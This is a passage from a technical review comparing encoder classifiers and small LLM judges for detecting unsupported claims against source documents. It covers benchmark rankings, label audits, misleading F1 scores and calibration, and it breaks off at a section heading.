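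A rough calculation shows how much of these differences could be chance. The test has about 1,200 claims. Suppose two equally good judges disagree on 20% of them, or 240 claims. Exactly one judge is right about each of these claims, and either is equally likely to be. Their numbers of correct verdicts would then typically differ by about √240, or 15 claims, which is 1.3 percentage points. The gap between FactCG and the plainly fine-tuned Llama model is only 0.9 points, so it could be chance. FaithLens's lead of 8.2 points over FactCG is more than six times the typical chance difference, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

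The Llama model with plain fine-tuning has the same architecture as FaithLens but doesn't have the same lead, so FaithLens's lead doesn't show that generative models are inherently better judges.

The choice of datasets can also change the ranking. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on six of the twelve datasets. AlignScore averaged 80.5%, ahead of FactCG (80.3%) and ClearCheck (79.4%) and 0.9 points behind MiniCheck-7B. On all twelve, AlignScore came last among these four judges, 5.1 points behind MiniCheck-7B. Its scores on the six shared datasets are the same in both studies, so the difference comes from the other six, especially AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries on which it scored 45.7%.

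Generative models of similar size can also perform very differently. Bai and colleagues trained two of them on the same 15,660 synthetic examples to find evidence, name the type of error and correct it. Qwen3-8B reached 83.7% on the six datasets, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 77.5%. That 6.2-point gap is much larger than the one between FactCG and the verdict-only Llama model. If Si and colleagues had used a different generative model for their plain fine-tuning, either side might have won clearly instead of nearly tying.

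### Can the document answer the question?

*Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) reports a near-tie on a different task: judging whether a document contains enough information to answer a question. A system could run this check before generating an answer and skip generation if the document isn't useful.

The earlier document about George Harrison can answer "When did Harrison's first solo album appear?" but not "Where was Harrison born?" A question makes no claim to check, so the model only has to recognize that the document gives a date for the album. To check the claim that the album appeared in 1970, the model also has to detect that the date is wrong. A model could do well on the first task and still miss many errors like this one.

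Abbes and colleagues used two question-answering datasets (SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA) and two search datasets (TREC-COVID and Touché). These are accuracies after fine-tuning, averaged over five training runs:

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA | TREC-COVID | Touché |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (encoder) | 68.8% | 86.1% | 62.8% | 79.6% |
| RoBERTa-large (encoder) | 90.2% | 88.5% | 75.7% | 79.2% |
| ModernBERT-base (encoder) | 86.4% | 89.2% | 75.9% | 81.3% |
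| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.8% | 84.0% | 50.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2% | 86.4% | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.1% | 92.3% | 75.5% | 86.1% |

RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, scores within a point of Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD 2.0 and TREC-COVID. The Llama model leads by about 3 to 7 points on the other two datasets, depending on the encoder. But RoBERTa-large and ModernBERT-base both beat the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on every dataset, and the 3-billion-parameter one on all but Touché. So a generative model may need several billion parameters to outperform these encoders on this task.

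Accuracy also differs between encoders. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are similar in size and design, but their scores on SQuAD 2.0 are 21 points apart. RoBERTa's main advantage is that it was trained for longer on more text, so a result for one encoder may not hold for another.

### Whole responses from RAGTruth

The widest gap comes from a study in which each judge gives one verdict on an entire response. In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) introduced a toolkit for detecting unsupported text and used it to compare judges on RAGTruth. They fine-tuned two encoders and the generative model Qwen3-4B on the same dataset with LoRA. The table gives AUROC for RAGTruth's answers, news summaries and business descriptions (here called data descriptions).

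| Judge | Trained on RAGTruth? | Answers | Summaries | Data descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | yes, with LoRA | 81.6% | 63.0% | 49.0% |
| ModernBERT-large | yes, with LoRA | 80.2% | 62.2% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | no | 76.1% | 64.2% | 79.0% |
| Small classifier on Qwen3-4B's internal vectors | classifier only | 86.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | yes, with LoRA | 93.5% | 91.8% | 93.4% |

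The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B leads DeBERTa by 12 points on answers, 29 on summaries and 44 on data descriptions. Its lead over the better encoder for each task ranges from 12 to 29 points.

The small classifier uses Qwen's internal vectors without changing Qwen or having it generate text, and it still beats both encoders on all three tasks, so generating a written verdict can't be the only reason for Qwen's advantage. RefChecker's experiments with Mistral, described earlier, had a similar result. Qwen's general training seems to have produced vectors that already contain much of the information a judge needs. Qwen3-4B is also about nine times the size of DeBERTa-v3-large, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of size.

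### An F1 score that means nothing

Parchiev and colleagues report that DeBERTa's AUROC on data descriptions is 49.0%, slightly worse than guessing. Yet its F1 for detecting flawed responses (those with any unsupported content) looks respectable at 78.3%.

A judge can get this score by flagging every response. Let p be the share of responses that are flawed. If the judge flags everything, its recall is 100% and its precision is p, so:

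F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2p / (1 + p)

If 64% of responses are flawed, F1 is 1.28 / 1.64, or about 78%.

RAGTruth's numbers fit this explanation. It reports that 68.6% of the data descriptions in the whole collection are flawed, but the share in the test set can differ. The test set has 900 data descriptions, six for each of 150 inputs. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to find the flawed ones, it had a recall of 100%, a precision of 64.3% and an F1 of 78.3%. A judge that flagged all 900 would get the same three figures if 579 of them were flawed. The flawed share can't be higher than 64.3%, because GPT-4-turbo caught every flawed description and 64.3% of the descriptions it flagged were flawed.

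DeBERTa's F1 matches to the decimal, so it almost certainly flagged everything or nearly everything too. This is likely because Parchiev and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the training data, and when a judge's scores contain no useful information, flagging every response gives the highest F1.

F1 therefore gives a misleading ranking. Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning has an F1 of 75.1%, lower than DeBERTa's, although its AUROC is 30 points higher. A judge could get an F1 of 78.3% without reading the responses. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B is well above that at 91.0%, but ModernBERT, at 82.6%, is only about 4 points above it.

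### Why one study finds a near-tie and the other a wide gap

Parchiev and colleagues tested DeBERTa and Qwen3-4B on other tasks as well, again after training both with LoRA. Arranging the results by the size of the gap shows a pattern:

| What the judge decides | DeBERTa AUROC | Qwen3-4B AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which characters of an answer are unsupported (PsiloQA) | 74.4% | 75.8% | 1.4 |
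| Whether a paragraph can answer a question (SQuAD 2.0) | 91.3% | 95.7% | 4.4 |
| Whether an answer to a SQuAD 2.0 question is grounded | 77.7% | 87.0% | 9.3 |
| Whether a RAGTruth answer is grounded | 81.6% | 93.5% | 11.9 |
| Whether a RAGTruth summary is grounded | 63.0% | 91.8% | 28.8 |
| Whether a RAGTruth data description is grounded | 49.0% | 93.4% | 44.4 |

The gap is small when the judge marks individual characters and widest when it gives a single verdict on a long text. The rows come from different datasets, so they differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that the gap depends on how much text each verdict covers.

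RAGTruth responses average 131 words. Niu and colleagues counted 14,289 marked errors in 7,664 flawed responses, an average of fewer than two per response. A label on a whole response doesn't identify which detail is wrong, so a judge trained on such labels has to infer it. FactCG's training examples are mostly single sentences, so each label covers much less text.

FactCG's result on RAGTruth supports this explanation. In LLM-AggreFact, where RAGTruth's responses appear as separate claims, FactCG's DeBERTa encoder has a balanced accuracy of 82.3% at a threshold of 50%, compared with 84.3% for GPT-4o. FactCG was not trained on RAGTruth, but it can detect many of the dataset's errors when it judges one claim at a time. Developers can also train an encoder on marked errors. *LettuceDetect* (2025) does this on RAGTruth, with an encoder that labels each token as supported or not.

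Input length could explain DeBERTa's failure on data descriptions, since structured data uses many tokens. Microsoft trained DeBERTa-v3 on inputs of up to 512 tokens, and the CNN/Daily Mail articles behind many of RAGTruth's summaries average 648 words. FactCG avoids very long inputs by splitting documents into pieces. Parchiev and colleagues don't give an input limit when they describe their set-up, but if they cut off each input at 512 tokens, DeBERTa may have missed part or all of some responses. This wouldn't explain ModernBERT's 62.2% on summaries, because ModernBERT accepts inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

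LoRA can't account for the whole pattern, since Parchiev and colleagues used it in every row of the table. But some of their encoder training runs seem to have failed. On SQuAD 2.0's questions, ModernBERT-large had an AUROC of exactly 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. Abbes and colleagues reached 86.4% accuracy on the same dataset with the smaller ModernBERT-base, after trying a range of learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. The larger version should be able to learn the task too, so its 50.0% is probably due to the training rather than the encoder's limits. DeBERTa's 49.0% on data descriptions may have a similar cause, especially since ModernBERT reached 79.6% there.

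Parchiev and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's success on SQuAD 2.0 to earlier NLI training, but their appendix links to Microsoft's basic DeBERTa-v3-large, which has no NLI training. If they used that version, DeBERTa had to learn what counts as support from RAGTruth alone, which has about 15,000 training responses in its original split. FactCG started from the same basic model but learned from 52,000 examples, including 21,000 from ANLI. Qwen3-4B had a head start because it could already judge responses fairly well before any fine-tuning.

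These explanations suggest that the RAGTruth result exaggerates encoders' weakness, but they don't show that the gap would disappear. In Si and colleagues' single-claim test, MiniCheck-7B scored 86.9% on RAGTruth and FactCG scored 79.6%. However, the test used only about 100 claims per dataset, and the two judges had different training data. A better test would be to fine-tune all the weights of FactCG's trained encoder on RAGTruth, then compare it with Qwen3-4B on both single claims and whole responses.

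### Could the judges be recognizing the author?

A judge trained on RAGTruth might also learn shortcuts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that artifacts in the dataset may correlate with the labels. It recommends reporting results for each task separately, as Parchiev and colleagues do.

The identity of the model that wrote a response is one possible shortcut, since the six models' error rates differ greatly. In Niu and colleagues' counts for data descriptions, 272 of GPT-3.5's 1,033 responses are flawed, compared with 983 of Llama-2-13B's. Suppose a judge ignores the source document, recognizes the author from its writing style, and gives every response by that author the same risk score. Using the counts for the whole collection, such a judge would have these AUROCs:

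| | Answers | Summaries | Data descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing only the author | 73% | 78% | 85% |
| Better of the two encoders | 81.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with LoRA | 93.5% | 91.8% | 93.4% |

The encoders do worse than this imaginary judge on two of the three tasks. The classifier on Qwen's internal vectors, at 85.3%, only matches it on data descriptions. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scores well above it on all three tasks, so recognizing which model wrote a text can't fully explain Qwen's results. It could still have helped, but it would help less on text from a model outside the six. FactCG and the verdict-only Llama model can't use this shortcut because neither was trained on RAGTruth.

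### Large general models for reference

On Si and colleagues' twelve datasets, several large models had the following macro-F1 scores without fine-tuning:

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% |
| o3 | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1% |

FactCG's encoder scores 78.2%, beating GPT-4o but falling almost 8 points behind GPT-5.2. FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are effectively tied, 0.3 points apart. More capable general models have appeared since GPT-5.2, so the tie doesn't show that a small judge matches the best models now available.

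These scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o scored 7 points higher in Seo and colleagues' study, even without worked examples, while MiniCheck-7B's scores in the two studies differ by only half a point. GPT-5.2 might also do better with a different prompt.

Parchiev and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller commercial model, on whole responses from RAGTruth without fine-tuning it. Its AUROC was 88.8% on answers, 82.0% on summaries and 86.8% on data descriptions. It beat both encoders on every task but scored 5 to 10 points below the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which had the advantage of training on labelled responses from the same dataset.

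## How far can the benchmark labels and scores be trusted?

Every score in the previous section depends on human labels, and some of those labels are wrong or debatable. Seo and colleagues audited a sample from 14 datasets and found such problems in about one label in six. Fixing these labels changed the judges' ranking, which matters when the scores of an encoder and a small LLM judge differ by only a point or two.

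### How the audit worked

The sample contained 1,749 claims from the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact and from HoVer, CoverBench and SciFact, a set of scientific claims. A language model had already removed claims that make no sense on their own, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." Seo and colleagues also dropped claims copied almost word for word from the document and balanced the two labels.

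Checking one claim by hand took about four minutes, so they used models to choose which labels to review:

1. Four large models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-405B) judged every claim and explained their reasoning. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini checked whether the reasoning behind these verdicts was complete, sound and consistent with the verdict. This left 344 claims.
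3. Two of the researchers read the reasoning for each remaining claim. They answered separately whether it was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

The two researchers counted the original label as wrong for 117 claims, where both accepted the reasoning and found nothing debatable. They agreed that the model was wrong for 68 claims and classed the other 159 as ambiguous. Their answers matched for only 52.4% of claims at first, so they rechecked many of the mismatches to rule out careless mistakes.

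The cleaned set, ClearFacts, has about 1,590 claims, including the 117 with corrected labels. The 159 ambiguous claims form a separate set, GrayFacts.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share of GrayFacts | Document | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | describes a fashion photographer called Richardson | names him as Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | quotes a betting company calling its tweet a joke and saying it meant no offence | the company apologized |
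| Knowledge | 20.1% | lists the consonant ɲ in a language | the language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds | the average is around 198 pounds |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these categories. Some readers would not call all four examples ambiguous. "Around 198" is a fair description of 197.9, so a different pair of reviewers might have counted that label as wrong rather than ambiguous.

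### Changes in the ranking

Seo and colleagues compared nine judges before and after the cleaning. The table gives their macro-F1 scores. The two "R1" models are versions of Qwen and Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model R1.

| Judge | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% (1st) | 86.0% (1st) | 26.7% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4% (2nd) | 81.2% (5th) | 30.9% |
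| o1 | 72.7% (3rd) | 85.4% (2nd) | 9.4% |
| R1-Qwen2.5-32B | 70.8% (4th) | 82.9% (3rd) | 8.7% |
| R1-Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7% (5th) | 81.7% (4th) | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.9% (6th) | 81.2% (6th) | 7.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7% (7th) | 79.5% (7th) | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.9% (8th) | 78.1% (8th) | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% (9th) | 67.2% (9th) | 13.5% |

MiniCheck-7B falls from second to fifth because the other judges gain more from the cleaning. It led o1 by 0.7 points before the cleaning and trails it by 4.2 afterward. It is only half a point behind R1-Llama, so its exact rank means little.

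The GrayFacts scores, which use the original labels, are far below chance. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is because the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. The selection method probably also explains much of the result. A claim could enter GrayFacts only if the verdict of one of the four large models contradicted its label, so any model with similar verdicts will also contradict most of those labels.

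### Did the models steer the audit?

The audit could find a wrong label only where at least one of the four models disagreed with it. If all four repeated an annotator's mistake, nobody reviewed the claim, and MiniCheck-7B was marked wrong even if it had judged the claim correctly. The reviewers also read the models' arguments before deciding, and those arguments had already passed three quality checks.

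As precautions, Seo and colleagues had people make the final decisions and left the four selecting models out of the ranking. The ranking does include some related models, such as o1, which comes from the same company as GPT-4o and o3-mini. But Qwen2.5-32B, which is unrelated to any of the four, gained 12.3 points, about as much as o1's 12.7. Large general models may apply similar standards for what counts as support, or they may be right more often than the original annotators.

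The same question applies to comparisons between small judges. On the original labels, ClearCheck scored 73.6% and MiniCheck-7B 73.4%, but on ClearFacts, ClearCheck leads by 2.6 points. ClearCheck was trained on answers written by Llama-3.1-405B, one of the four models used to choose which labels to review, so part of its lead may come from reasoning like that model.

Chen and colleagues measured an extreme form of this effect on TRIVIA+, their set of answers with human labels. A large language model prompted with a few examples had an F1 of 69.2% against the human labels, but 92.9% against labels that a language model had produced with the same basic judging prompt. The fine-tuned Mistral 7B's F1 rose much less, from 66.3% to 70.8%. Seo and colleagues' human review should prevent an effect this large, although it can't correct labels that nobody reviewed.

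Explanations written by models can also sway the people reviewing labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two people reconsider disputed labels in two sets of news summaries after reading explanations from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When both models contradicted the original label, the final decision matched theirs in 70 of 84 cases. When only GPT-5 Mini did, the final decision matched its answer in 4 of 22, so the reviewers weren't accepting every explanation. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations can influence reviewers, but they had no comparison group that worked without explanations, so the size of this influence is unknown.

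Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16% figure to the full datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced the claims and didn't check every label. Filtering removed many unclear claims, which makes 16% too low, but balancing probably makes it too high for some datasets. Balancing made "unsupported" labels much more common in datasets such as AggreFact-CNN, where they are normally rare, and the totals before and after cleaning imply that at least 180 of the 276 problem labels were originally "unsupported".

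### Errors that annotators missed

Other audits mostly found the opposite problem, that annotators had accepted text with unsupported details. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports errors in 128 of 500 summaries labelled consistent in *DeFacto*, a set of human-checked summaries. A language model suggested possible errors, and people reviewed them.

RAGTruth has the same problem. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe a second annotation of 408 of its answers and summaries that raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. They then re-examined 2,675 responses themselves. A language model flagged 1,546 labels, which two of the researchers reviewed, and the new labels contain 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination as the old ones. Models helped choose the cases here too, but in a spot check of 70 unflagged labels, more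 than 98% were correct.

The instructions may explain why the audits reach different conclusions. Seo and colleagues told their four models that a document need only strongly imply a claim, which makes a "supported" label more likely. Yu and colleagues count every detail missing from the document as an error. A judge's score can therefore depend on which standard the auditors chose.

Errors that the annotators missed also make it harder to interpret the wide gap between Qwen3-4B and the encoders on whole RAGTruth responses. Qwen3-4B was trained on the original annotators' labels, and Parchiev and colleagues tested it on more of them. Part of its AUROC of 92% to 94% may reflect an ability to predict what those annotators would mark. Encoders can also learn to miss the errors the annotators missed. LettuceDetect's encoder, also trained on RAGTruth, caught only 23.3% of the flawed responses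 in the relabelled set of 408, although 92.1% of the responses it flagged were flawed. It may have learned the annotators' omissions, but a cautious threshold could also produce this combination of low recall and high precision.

### Errors written on request

Some datasets avoid the search for errors by asking a language model to write them. The label is then known in advance, unless the model fails to follow the instruction. As mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Mistral 7B did far better on one such dataset, HaluEval, than on RAGTruth's natural errors. The table adds TRIVIA+ and a judge without fine-tuning:

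| Test set | Origin of the errors | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B, F1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompt only, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | written on request | 99.6% | 82.5% |
| RAGTruth, answers only | natural | 67.1% | 61.7% |
| TRIVIA+ | natural | 66.3% | 69.4% |

The fine-tuned model leads by 17 points on HaluEval but trails by 3 on TRIVIA+. A developer who relied on HaluEval would overestimate the value of fine-tuning and might choose the wrong judge.

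Chen and colleagues also converted the examples into vectors with Laurer's large DeBERTa classifier and plotted them, using the training labels to arrange the plot. HaluEval's wrong answers were grouped separately from its correct ones, while flawed and correct answers were mixed together in the other two datasets. This fits the earlier explanation that errors written on request have recognizable patterns.

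Half of HaluEval's answers are wrong, compared with 29% of RAGTruth's and 35% of TRIVIA+'s, so a judge that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67% on HaluEval, 45% on RAGTruth's answers and 52% on TRIVIA+. HaluEval's documents are also shorter, but length can't explain most of the difference in scores, because the fine-tuned model reached only 72.5% even on TRIVIA+'s shortest documents.

The labels in TRIVIA+ are also imperfect. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and 89% of the time when two agreed. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels per example.

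### Judges with similar scores and different verdicts

Two judges can have the same average score while rejecting different claims. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five judges on LLM-AggreFact's validation data, splitting RAGTruth into its four sources to make 14 datasets. The judges were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, MiniCheck-FT5 and a RoBERTa version of MiniCheck.

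GPT-4-turbo and the 7-billion-parameter judge had similar balanced accuracies, 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often rejected different claims. Godbole and Jia took the claims that at least one of these two judges rejected and measured the share that both rejected. That share was below half on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. A team studying its system's mistakes would therefore see a different set depending on which judge it used.

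Balanced accuracy also hides which kind of error a judge makes. At a threshold of 50%, the encoder and the larger MiniCheck judge had these averages:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa (encoder) | 73.3% | 24.4% | 29.0% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 76.7% | 30.6% | 16.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter judge has the higher score, but the encoder lets fewer unsupported claims through. The encoder's main weakness is false alarms. A different threshold would change this balance, so the table doesn't show that encoders are inherently stricter.

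These differences affect estimates of how often a language model makes unsupported claims. For one model that summarized interviews, human annotators marked 20.4% of claims as unsupported. GPT-4-turbo's estimate was 12.7%, the 7-billion-parameter judge's was 18.7% and the encoder's was 35.6%, even though GPT-4-turbo and the encoder had nearly identical balanced accuracies on that dataset. On RAGTruth's answers, the 7-billion-parameter judge's estimates were off by 14.4 points on average. Choosing a threshold that made its estimate correct for one language model cut the average error for the others to 3.4 points, but choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy raised the average error from 14.4 to 20.2 points.

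Godbole and Jia identified two biases. The first is that all five judges rely heavily on shared wording, measured as the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the document. In summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the document's wording. They also often rejected supported claims that paraphrased it. The second is that judges that read a long document in separate pieces tend to reject claims whose evidence is spread across those pieces.

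The study assumes that the human labels are accurate, which is doubtful for RAGTruth. Its annotators marked 3.6% of Llama-2-70B's answer claims as unsupported, while the five judges' estimates were all between 21% and 32%. Godbole and Jia count the difference as overestimation by the judges, but the annotators may have missed some unsupported claims that the judges detected.

### What a gap of one or two points means

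Wrong labels don't always change which judge scores higher. If a share e of the labels is wrong and each judge is as accurate on the mislabelled claims as on the rest, the measured gap in accuracy is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. With the 6.7% of wrong labels found in the audit, a true gap of 2 points would be measured as about 1.7 points.

Wrong labels can distort the gap between two judges if one repeats the annotators' mistakes more often than the other. Suppose 67 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and one judge repeats 40 of these mistakes while the other repeats 20. These mistakes give the first judge a 2-point advantage, although the second is right about 20 more of the mislabeled claims. Correcting the labels would reverse that advantage, moving the gap by 4 points. Seo and colleagues corrected labels and also removed ambiguous claims, which moved the gap between o1 and MiniCheck-7B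 by 4.9 points and the gap between ClearCheck and MiniCheck-7B by 2.4.

A difference of one or two points between an encoder and a small LLM judge is therefore too small to show which is better. This includes the 0.9-point gap between FactCG's encoder and the Llama model that gives only a verdict, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's 1.8-point lead over FactCG without tuned thresholds. FaithLens's 8.2-point lead over FactCG is stronger evidence of a real difference, but some of it could still come from the labels, since large language models influenced both FaithLens's training data and the selection of labels for ClearFacts.

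Seo and colleagues' audit included no encoder, so it doesn't show how much cleaning the labels would change an encoder's score relative to a small LLM judge's. Researchers could measure this by having people relabel every claim on which the two judges disagree, without seeing either judge's verdict or reasoning. Claims on which the judges agree can't affect the difference in their accuracy, and both judges would have equal influence over which labels people check.

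## Can the judge's score be read as a probability?

A score of 90% doesn't necessarily mean a claim has a 90% chance of being supported. Encoders and small LLM judges both tend to give scores that are too extreme. A developer needs labelled claims to detect and correct this, and a correction that works on one kind of text may fail on another.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

A judge is calibrated if its scores match the share of claims that are really supported. Of all the claims it scores at about 80%, for example, about 80% should be supported. To check this, a developer groups labelled claims by score and compares each group's average score with its share of supported claims. Here is an invented example with 100 claims:

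| Score | Claims | Average score | Really supported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | 20 | 5% | 6 (30%) | 25 points |
| 34–66% | 10 | 50% | 6 (60%) | 10 points |
| 67–100% | 70 | 97% | 56 (80%) | 17 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group. Here it is (20 × 25 + 10 × 10 + 70 × 17) / 100, or 17.9 points. Real studies usually use 10 or 15 groups. Rafe and Das note in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) that the result depends on how the groups are drawn. Figures from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

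The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number T before the softmax step. The developer chooses the T that makes the correct labels most probable on a labelled sample. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme. For a judge with two labels, the logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), so a score of 97% has a logit of 3.48. With T = 2.5, the logit becomes 1.39 and the score falls to 80%. A score of 5% rises to 23.5%, and a score of 50% does not change. If every claim in the table had its group's average score, this scaling would reduce calibration error from 17.9 to about 2.3 points.

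Temperature scaling never moves a two-label score across 50% or changes the order of the claims, so AUROC and the verdicts at a 50% threshold stay the same. A judge that is too strict or too lenient also needs a shift. Platt scaling adds one by replacing the logit with a × logit + b, where the developer fits a and b to labelled data. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, a score of 20% becomes 53%.

*EviGen* (2026) applied Platt scaling, fitted on 200 patients, to a model that checks steps in written clinical reasoning, and reports a calibration error of 2.8 points afterward. If that error was measured on the same 200 patients, it is probably too low.

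### Calibration and ranking

A judge that gave every claim a score of 80% would be perfectly calibrated on a set where 80% of claims are supported, but its scores wouldn't help find the unsupported ones. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Platt scaling cut the calibration error of an uncertainty signal from 18.2 to 2.1 points, although the signal's AUROC was only 59.9%. The signal measured a model's uncertainty when answering general-knowledge questions, not when checking claims against a source document.

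*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to return calibrated probabilities. Across benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour by language models, including unsupported claims, its median AUROC was 88.6% but its median calibration error was 16.8 points. Jev ranked most cases correctly, but its average probability didn't match how common the misbehaviour was in each benchmark. Its calibration error was lower, between 6.6 and 11.6 points, on data from LLM-AggreFact and SummEdits, a set of edited summaries.

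### Why encoder scores crowd near 0 and 1

Training penalizes an encoder by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives the correct label. The penalty is 0.105 at 90%, 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%. Widening the gap between the logits reduces the penalty even on examples the encoder already labels correctly, so continued training pushes scores towards the ends of the scale. The encoder is usually right less often on new text than on its training data, so these extreme scores tend to overstate how likely it is to be right on new text.

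Training labels also contribute to overconfidence, because each pair normally has a single label even if people would disagree about it. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested MNLI-trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 classifiers on 3,113 pairs, each labelled by 100 people. An entailment score of 70% should mean that about 70 of the 100 people chose entailment, but both classifiers were severely overconfident. Corrections fitted to the majority label still left errors of 10 to 12 points, while methods that allowed for disagreement reduced the error to about 3 or 4. A grounding check on a borderline claim has the same problem, because a score near 100% hides that reasonable readers would disagree.

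*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work in which fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models were well calibrated. But calibration seems to depend a lot on the kind of text. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), encoders fine-tuned to label emotions had calibration errors of about 13 points on the kind of text they had trained on and 20 to 23 points on other kinds. Temperature scaling with labels from the new text cut the error there to about 6 points, while reusing a temperature from the original text left it at 10 to 12. Emotion labelling is a different task, but the text changes in a similar way when an NLI classifier trained mostly on single sentences judges retrieved passages.

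### What a different threshold can recover

If most of a judge's scores fall on one side of 50%, it gives almost every claim the same verdict. The news summaries in AggreFact-CNN show how much this can cost. The table gives balanced accuracy from *MiniCheck*, with tuned scores from a later retest in the last column:

| Judge | Threshold of 50% | Tuned threshold | Tuned threshold, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
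| SummaC-ZS | 51.1% | 63.0% | 62.7% |
| AlignScore | 52.4% | 62.6% | 63.5% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 69.9% | 71.5% | 70.1% |

A balanced accuracy of 52.4% means that AlignScore accepted supported claims only 4.8 percentage points more often than unsupported ones. With a better threshold, the difference was about 25 points. MiniCheck-FT5's lead over AlignScore in balanced accuracy shrank from 17.5 points to 8.9, so about half of the gap on these summaries came from a misplaced threshold. The rest reflects either poorer ranking or chance, since the set has few unsupported claims.

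SummaC-CV, a relative of SummaC-ZS with an extra trained layer, gained the most. Its balanced accuracy on FactCheck-GPT rose from 53.4% to 74.3%. Tuning can reduce accuracy when the validation claims differ from the test claims. It lowered AlignScore's result on AggreFact-XSum from 71.4% to 69.6%.

*MiniCheck* notes that most checkers give scores near the extremes, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. A large change can still help. For example, unsupported claims may score 98% and supported ones 99.9%, in which case the best threshold may lie between those scores. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers recommend exploring separate thresholds in practice, though they say the largest language models gain little from them.

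### Getting a confidence score from a small LLM judge

A generative judge offers three main sources of confidence:

| Source | How a developer gets it | Extra computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | almost none | needs access to the probabilities, which are often too extreme |
| Stated confidence | asks the model for a number | a few more tokens | the answers cluster on a few high values |
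| Repeated samples | runs the judge several times and counts the verdicts | ten times as much for ten runs | gives only a few possible scores |

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates the token probability by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that express the same verdict, which could include both "Yes" and "YES". It also explains that a developer should keep this number instead of only the written verdict, because with just two possible verdicts, a great many claims tie and most of the information about their order is lost. But the number isn't automatically a good probability. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that neither learning to predict the next token nor later training on human preferences requires a model's probability for an answer to match how often that answer is right.

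A model's stated confidence is often less informative than its token probabilities. Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, asked three large models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. More than 99% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and none was below 3. Chegini and colleagues also got much worse results from stated confidence than from token probabilities, as described earlier. But Rafe and Das got mixed results when they compared the two methods on the same model, using six benchmarks, none of which tests grounding. Measured by the average squared distance between the probabilities and the correct answers, each method was better on three benchmarks.

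Repeated samples add little when the judge answers directly. If the probability of "Yes" is 97%, ten runs will all return "Yes" about 74% of the time. Estimating that probability by counting answers also takes more compute than reading it from the model. Sampling is more useful when the judge reasons first, because the reasoning can differ from run to run.

A fourth option is to train a small classifier on the judge's internal vectors to predict whether its verdict is right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that this gave better calibration than stated confidence or repeated samples, with about a tenth of the computation. Training the classifier requires labelled examples and access to the judge's internals.

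### How written reasoning distorts the final probability

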